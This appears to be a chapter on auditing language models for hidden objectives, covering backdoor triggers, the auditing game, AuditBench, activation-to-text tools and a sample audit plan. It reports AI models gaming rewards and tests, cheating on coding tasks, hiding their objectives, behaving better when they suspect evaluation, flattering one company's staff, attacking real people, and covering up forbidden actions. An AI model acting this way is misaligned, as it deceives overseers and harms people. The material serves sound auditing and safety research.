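These results concern the worst case. The proofs use networks built to contain hard puzzles, and trained networks may be easier. Still, the results mean that no known fast method is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network, so an auditor should not assume that a search has found it.

Adolfi and colleagues also identified an easier goal, the quasi-minimal circuit, which works and contains at least one component whose removal would break it. If the components are deleted one at a time from a list, the full network works and the empty one doesn't, so some single deletion must break a working circuit. A binary search through the list finds such a deletion in about log2 n checks, or 20 for a million components. The resulting circuit may still contain many unnecessary components.

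### Circuits with proofs

Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs, so it might fail on an input just outside the sample. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use software that can prove statements about whole ranges of inputs. Their first guarantee is that the circuit C stays close to the full network G on every input z in a chosen region:

‖C(z) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ.

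For an image classifier, the region might include every image whose pixels differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount. The researchers join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same input to both. The software then tries to prove that no input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than δ.

The second guarantee from Hadad and colleagues is that the circuit keeps working for every combination of values that the components outside it could take for inputs in the region. Researchers often set these components to zero or to an average value instead, and a different choice might change the result.

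They also distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using a small example. A network has two input bits, x1 and x2, and six components:

- v1 computes x2
- v2 and v3 each compute x1
- v4 and v5 each compute x1 XOR x2
- v6 always gives 0

The network combines all six with XOR. The duplicates cancel out, so its output is x2.

| Type of circuit | Requirement, besides giving the right output | Example |
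|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some particular component breaks it | v1, v2, v3, v4, v5 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit works | v1 |

An auditor could still remove v2 and v3 from the second circuit, because they cancel each other. Hadad and colleagues show that if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, every locally minimal circuit is also subset-minimal, so nothing more can be removed. The XOR example doesn't meet this condition, because v1 works alone but v1 and v2 together do not.

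Stronger guarantees need more checks. For n components, the number of checks grows with log n for a quasi-minimal circuit but can grow with n² for a locally minimal one. With 1,000 components, that is about 10 checks versus up to about a million, and each check may require a slow proof.

The researchers tested their methods on image classifiers that are standard in research on proving properties of neural networks. Tiny changes to the input could break circuits found by sampling, while the new circuits were proven to hold throughout a given range of inputs. These classifiers are far smaller than modern language models. Text also has no obvious equivalent of a small change to every pixel, so an auditor would first have to decide which range of inputs the proof should cover.

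Proving that a circuit is minimal also doesn't prove that it is the only minimal one. The example with six components has five subset-minimal circuits: v1 alone, and the four pairs that combine v2 or v3 with v4 or v5. A proof of minimality doesn't establish what the components compute, either.

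## Using the method to look for hidden objectives

An auditor looking for a hidden objective only needs to learn whether any surviving candidate contains an objective that the developers did not want. If 1,000 candidates survive and none contains such an objective, the auditor doesn't need to find out which of them the network runs.

Whether a model has a hidden objective also depends less on the network's inner steps. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) define a model as having an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across a wide variety of settings, including some that did not come up in training. The objective is hidden if the model generally doesn't disclose it when asked. Under this definition, two algorithms that agree on every input either both have the objective or both lack it. The thousands of explanations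 that Méloux and colleagues counted for one XOR network would therefore not be a problem here. The important differences between candidates are in how they behave on inputs that the auditor has not tried.

### What the auditor can say

| Survivors | What the auditor can say | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| all harmless | no candidate with the objective fits the evidence | whether the list included the right candidate |
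| some harmless, some not | the evidence doesn't settle the question, and these are the inputs on which the harmful candidates would act | whether the model has the objective |
| none | the list lacks the right candidate, or a result is wrong | everything about the objective |

If every survivor contains the objective, the auditor has found it, provided that the right candidate was on the list.

When both harmless and harmful candidates survive, the share that are harmless doesn't measure how likely the model is to be safe. Ten harmless survivors and one harmful one don't imply a ten-in-eleven chance of safety, because the auditor may have written down more versions of the harmless goal. Treating an empty version space as evidence of safety is a worse mistake, because the harmless candidates were ruled out along with the harmful ones.

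### One trigger among a million

Suppose a model's input consists of twenty yes/no facts about a request, and the model behaves well on every combination of them except perhaps one. The auditor's list then has one harmless candidate and 2^20 = 1,048,576 harmful ones, one for each combination that could be the trigger.

Each new combination on which the model behaves well removes one harmful candidate. After 10,000 different tests without incident, 1,038,576 harmful candidates remain, or about 99%. If the auditor started with a 50% probability that the model had a trigger, that probability is now 49.8%. Bringing it down to 5% would take about 993,000 tests.

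Choosing the tests more carefully doesn't help, because each test can check only one trigger. The first test gives an expected 0.00002 bits of information about which trigger is correct.

The calculation with a million candidates applies to narrow triggers, which have no visible effect until the auditor hits them exactly. Many unwanted behaviours are easier to find. For example, a model that flatters everyone who works for a certain company would do so on many prompts. If a behaviour appears on 1% of the prompts the auditor samples from, 300 random tests will probably expose it.

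Evidence from inside the network can change the count because a model that reacts to one combination has to detect it somewhere. In the simplest case, a single neuron adds 1 for every fact that matches the trigger, subtracts 19, and outputs zero if the total is negative. Its output is above zero only when all twenty facts match. On an input with 12 matches, the total is −7 before the neuron sets it to zero. If the auditor changes one fact, that total becomes −6 or −8, which shows whether the trigger includes the new value or the old one. Each change halves the number of possible triggers, so 21 runs are enough to find the trigger, and the model's output may stay normal throughout.

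The auditor may not need the trigger, because holding that neuron at 1 on an ordinary input would produce the bad behaviour. An auditor who didn't know which neuron to choose could try them all. In a network with 10,000 neurons, this would take 10,000 runs, the same number as before, but together they would cover every possible trigger, because the number of runs needed now depends on the number of neurons instead of the number of inputs.

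Trained networks are rarely this easy to audit, partly because they may spread the detector over many neurons, so that no single one produces the behaviour. Forcing an activation may also cause behaviour that no real input would cause, as with the false carry feature in Llama 3.1 8B. A bad result therefore needs further investigation, and a trigger may still exist when the test finds nothing. Still, an auditor can sometimes identify a poisoned model without finding its trigger, as GPT-6 Astra did with Goworek and colleagues' model.

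Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. It claims that unknown severe misalignment is "very unlikely" if it is pervasive, meaning that it would affect the model's behaviour generally. For severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, it claims that the expected harm is low. This second claim is a weaker statement about the model itself, which fits the arithmetic, since ordinary tests provide much more evidence about pervasive behaviour than about rare behaviour.

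### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The candidates "behaves well" and "behaves well when tested" make the same prediction for every input that the model takes to be a test, so no number of such inputs can separate them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reported its figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

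On the most pessimistic reading, the model changes its behaviour whenever this possibility occurs to it. Then only 4% of runs, or 40 out of 1,000, could separate the two candidates. If the model misbehaved in 1% of the runs in which it suspected nothing, an auditor would have only a 33% chance of seeing this at least once in 1,000 runs, and would need about 7,500 runs for a 95% chance.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, or believe it and behave the same anyway. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls behaving the same despite this belief evaluation invariance, and argues that it matters more than awareness. In Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects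 that Anthropic says little about the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

An auditor can measure the effect by keeping the task the same and changing what the model is told about it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. An auditor who saw only the 7% would have underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheats without the line. The experiment took a couple of days and covers one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it separates the two candidates, which more tests of the usual kind would not do.

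Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the evaluation. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. This suggests a harmless candidate algorithm, in which the model attacks only people it believes are not real. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, which counts against that candidate. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

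### The auditing game

To test whether auditors can discover a hidden objective, researchers need a model whose objective they already know. Marks and colleagues created one from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its objective was to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even when it knew users would not want this. Reward models imitate human judgements and score a language model's answers during training.

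The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 errors in reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and give lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors and trained it to hide why it did so.

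At this point there were two explanations for its behaviour. It might have learned 47 separate habits, or it might have learned the general objective. Marks and colleagues ran two experiments to separate them:

- They checked whether the model also exploited the five errors that they had left out of the reward stage. Separate habits would not predict this.
- They put a news article about a brand-new error in the prompt and asked about something else. To make sure that the model wasn't just suggestible, they compared the result with articles that attributed similar preferences to other groups, such as mathematicians.

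The model exploited the left-out errors more often as training progressed, and it responded more to new reward-model errors than to the preferences of other groups. Both results favour the general objective. This is the study's clearest example of using experiments to discriminate between rival hypotheses, and it came from the people who built the model and already had both hypotheses in mind.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it was. Near the end, they had to explain its odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list the behaviours with the same cause. A team succeeded if it attributed the habit to errors in reward models and identified more than 90% of those errors.

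| Team | Access | Route | Hours until discovery (total researcher-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weights and training data | an internal feature led to the documents | 1.5 (1.5) |
| 2 | weights and training data | odd behaviours, then internal features | 11 (31) |
| 3 | weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | forced the opening of answers, then searched the data | 6 (10) |
| 4 | conversations with the model only | did not find the objective | more than 14 (more than 70) |

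Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that researchers interpret by looking at the texts that activate them most. One researcher on team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and went through almost 200 of the most active features. One of these features was also strongly active on the invented documents about reward models, which made up only one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million texts the team had received.

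Team 3 wrote the first words of the model's answer, including a phrase about what it should remember not to mention, and had the model continue it hundreds of times. Some continuations mentioned reward models and a study from Oxford. The team was about to search the data for these terms when another search, for a fictional person's name, turned up one of the documents. Marks and colleagues regard that name as an accident of how they generated the texts and don't think it changed the outcome.

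Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It could not rule out that the model behaved oddly because its developers had trained those behaviours directly. The other teams could have tested this explanation with the training data. If it were true, the data should contain examples of poems that end by discussing themselves, but it contained none.

Marks and colleagues don't describe the game in terms of version spaces. In those terms, the successful teams won by finding a text that stated the answer, and the account of how they did it doesn't show them keeping a list of candidates and eliminating them one by one. Team 4 could have run the experiment with the news article, which needs only a prompt. But nobody runs that experiment without first suspecting that reward models are involved, and Team 4 didn't have that candidate.

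The game was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the training data included documents that explicitly described what the model had learned. Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search for texts similar in meaning to team 1's sentence ranked one of these documents 20th, without using the audited model. The features still had an advantage, because they led to the documents from examples of the odd behaviour, such as a recipe with chocolate in it, where the search usually failed.

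Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B. Marks and colleagues had found it useful to have the model complete a text about "the assistant", which exposed information about the errors in 11.4% of samples. On the new model, the rate fell to near zero after training in concealment. One feature from a general-purpose sparse autoencoder, which had not been trained on the invented documents, was active both on those documents and when the model exploited an error. But it is also active on chemistry and other technical text, and nobody tested whether an auditor without advance knowledge would have noticed it.

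### AuditBench

Four teams and one model are too few for comparing methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations on AI safety. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of teaching it (example conversations or documents describing it) with two ways of training the model not to confess.

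The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 and can chat with the model in every configuration. The researchers tested 13 configurations, mostly by adding one tool at a time, and ran each 16 times per model, for a total of 11,648 investigations. At the end of each investigation, the agent submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if another model judges that at least one of them captures the behaviour.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
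|---|---|
| chat only | 35.5% |
| text completion, with another model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| making the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| forcing the start of answers, with the same help | 51.6% |
| any of these three without help | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

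Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the same tools did slightly worse than chat alone. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of twelve scored below it. These models are probably a better guide to a real audit than the easy ones, since a developer who doesn't know about an objective won't have written documents describing it.

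Much of the useful evidence never became a correct hypothesis. The researchers give three reasons:

- The agent neglected good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, it never used it.
- It followed false leads. Models adjusted to be more honest often confessed to faults they did not have.
- It misread accurate evidence. One model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent took it for sycophancy.

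In another case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of giving the model an impossible problem. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that generating the right hypothesis from a large space of possibilities is hard, even though checking whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easy.

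Much of the difficulty lies in coming up with the list of possible behaviours. An agent given the names of the 14 behaviours could pick ten at random, without investigating anything, and be right 71% of the time. The best tool reached only 58% because the agent had to produce the list itself.

AuditBench comes closer to a version space than the auditing game does. As Sheshadri and colleagues describe it, the agent keeps a research log and a directory of candidate behaviours, which it cuts to at most ten at the end. But the description doesn't require the agent to delete a candidate only when a result contradicts it, or to choose the next question by comparing what the candidates predict. In the terms used here, a successful run ends with mixed survivors, one of which is right, and the agent would still need experiments to find out which.

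Some runs did include good discriminating experiments. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting alone. When it had the model write users' messages, many of the fictional users worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different AI companies, which tested whether it flattered everyone or only people from Anthropic. With the tool for generating users' messages, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

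### Turning activations into text

If the main difficulty is thinking of the right candidate, a tool that suggests candidates is valuable even if it is sometimes wrong. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models for this purpose. One model turns an activation h into a text z. The other turns the text back into an activation R(z). Training reduces the average of

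‖h − R(z)‖²,

so the text has to contain enough information to rebuild the activation. The finished pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, and some of it is false. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the text named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. The text was right about general themes more often than about specific details, and statements that recurred at several nearby positions were more reliable than isolated ones.

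The researchers gave the tool to AI agents investigating the model from the auditing game. These agents found the cause of its behaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the training data. Team 4 had failed without the data, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the agents could use the model's activations and team 4 could not. The agents' success still shows that an audit of this model can succeed without finding a document that states the answer.

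Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the tool to generate hypotheses and other methods to check them. Several of their own investigations followed this pattern, and in some of them a reader can identify the rival explanations, although the researchers don't list them.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. It answered one prompt that mentioned vodka in Russian. The texts suggested that the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker, and this idea appeared before the word "vodka". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so the word "vodka" alone was not responsible. They later found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

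In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. It might have planned to deceive the user, or it might have worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. Deception appeared in the texts only at the point where the model gave the answer. A separate method, which estimates how much each feature affects an output, showed that the model relied more on its own earlier result than on the tool's. This supports the second explanation, though neither method involved directly changing the supposed plan to see what would happen.

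The strongest evidence comes from an intervention. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. They then edited the text for one activation so that it described a penalty instead of a reward, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model gave odd numbers more often after this edit than after a random change of the same kind. If the text had been unrelated to why the model chose even numbers, the edit should have worked no better than the random change.

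The tool also offers a way to distinguish a model that behaves well from one that does so only when tested. In one safety test, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Opus 4.6 didn't, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the tool's texts described the situation as a constructed scenario. Nobody can check such a description directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the scenarios more realistic and, as expected, found fewer signs of suspicion in the texts. The tool flagged such signs in two of 50 transcripts of real programming work, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

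An auditor can use these texts to add a candidate to the list, but shouldn't delete one just because it doesn't appear in them. The tool leaves out part of each activation, and an objective could be in the missing part.

### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

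One of Lindsey's reasons is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people can learn less from reading their outputs and reasoning. In AISI's tests, 凤凰网科技 reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these figures, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

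The other main reason is that AI systems have already misbehaved seriously, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which features of the situation influenced it. These questions are narrower than the question of how the whole network works.

Lindsey also acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic now uses it to monitor its models while they are in use. But the team doesn't consider these monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In an audit, a clean reading from such a monitor should make a harmful candidate less probable but not eliminate it. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful objective, and the monitor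 would miss it 30% of the time. If the monitor never raises false alarms, a clean reading lowers the chance to about 3%.

The change suggests that, for now, an audit of a large model should check whether the model has a given property, because nobody can yet write down the candidates for the whole algorithm. It doesn't show that full explanation is impossible.

### An audit plan for one suspected objective

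Suppose a company suspects that its coding assistant aims to pass whatever checks it expects, whether or not the code works. No published audit has followed the plan below, and the numbers in it are only illustrative. It starts with four candidates:

- **Honest:** the assistant solves the task or reports that it can't.
- **Habit:** it takes certain shortcuts because its training examples contained them, whether or not they pay off.
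- **Test-passer:** it takes a shortcut whenever it expects the shortcut to pass the checks.
- **Careful test-passer:** it does the same, but only if it doesn't suspect an evaluation.

The last two contain the unwanted objective. Habit is a fault that the company should fix, but it isn't a hidden objective.

The three possible experiments, A, B and C, all use programming tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. A presents the task with nothing added. B adds a line saying the task is part of a benchmark of the assistant's behaviour. C adds a warning that further, hidden tests will expose any shortcut.

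| Candidate | Unwanted objective? | Shortcuts in A | Shortcuts in B | Shortcuts in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | no | rare | rare | rare |
| Habit | no | common | common | common |
| Test-passer | yes | common | common | rare |
| Careful test-passer | yes | common | rare | rare |

The auditor gives Honest a probability of 70% and the others 10% each. To choose the first experiment, they calculate each experiment's expected information gain about the objective, ignoring which exact candidate is right. The gain is 0.45 bits for A, 0.09 for B and 0.03 for C, so they run A first.

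Experiment A works only if the assistant takes the tasks for real work. The auditor adapts them from real users' requests and counts only runs in which neither the written reasoning nor the activations show suspicion of a test. If 96% of runs show suspicion, the auditor will need about 1,250 attempts to get 50 usable runs. The auditor also runs the same check on tasks that openly say they are tests, to measure how often the check misses suspicion. If it misses a lot, a good result in Experiment A can't rule out the careful test-passer.

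Before starting, the auditor defines "rare" as at most 2% of runs and "common" as at least 20%, and decides that five or more shortcuts in 50 runs will count as common. An assistant with a true rate of 2% would have five or more shortcuts less than 1% of the time, and one with a true rate of 20% would have fewer than five about 2% of the time.

If shortcuts are rare in A, only Honest remains. If they are common, the auditor runs C. If shortcuts are also common in C, only Habit remains. If they are rare in C, both test-passers remain, and the auditor can stop without running B because both have the hidden objective.

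The auditor stops when all the surviving candidates agree about the objective, or after 3,000 runs. If the candidates still disagree after 3,000 runs, the auditor reports that the question is open and lists those that remain. Before reporting agreement, the auditor also gives the assistant 300 ordinary tasks chosen at random. If the assistant does anything that no surviving candidate predicts, the list is incomplete, and the auditor has to add candidates and start again.

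If only Honest survives, the report could read: "Of the four explanations we considered, only honest work fits the results. Our tests would probably have detected a model that takes shortcuts on 20% of impossible tasks, but had about a 40% chance of missing one that takes them on 10%. They would almost certainly have missed a shortcut that depends on one rare trigger."
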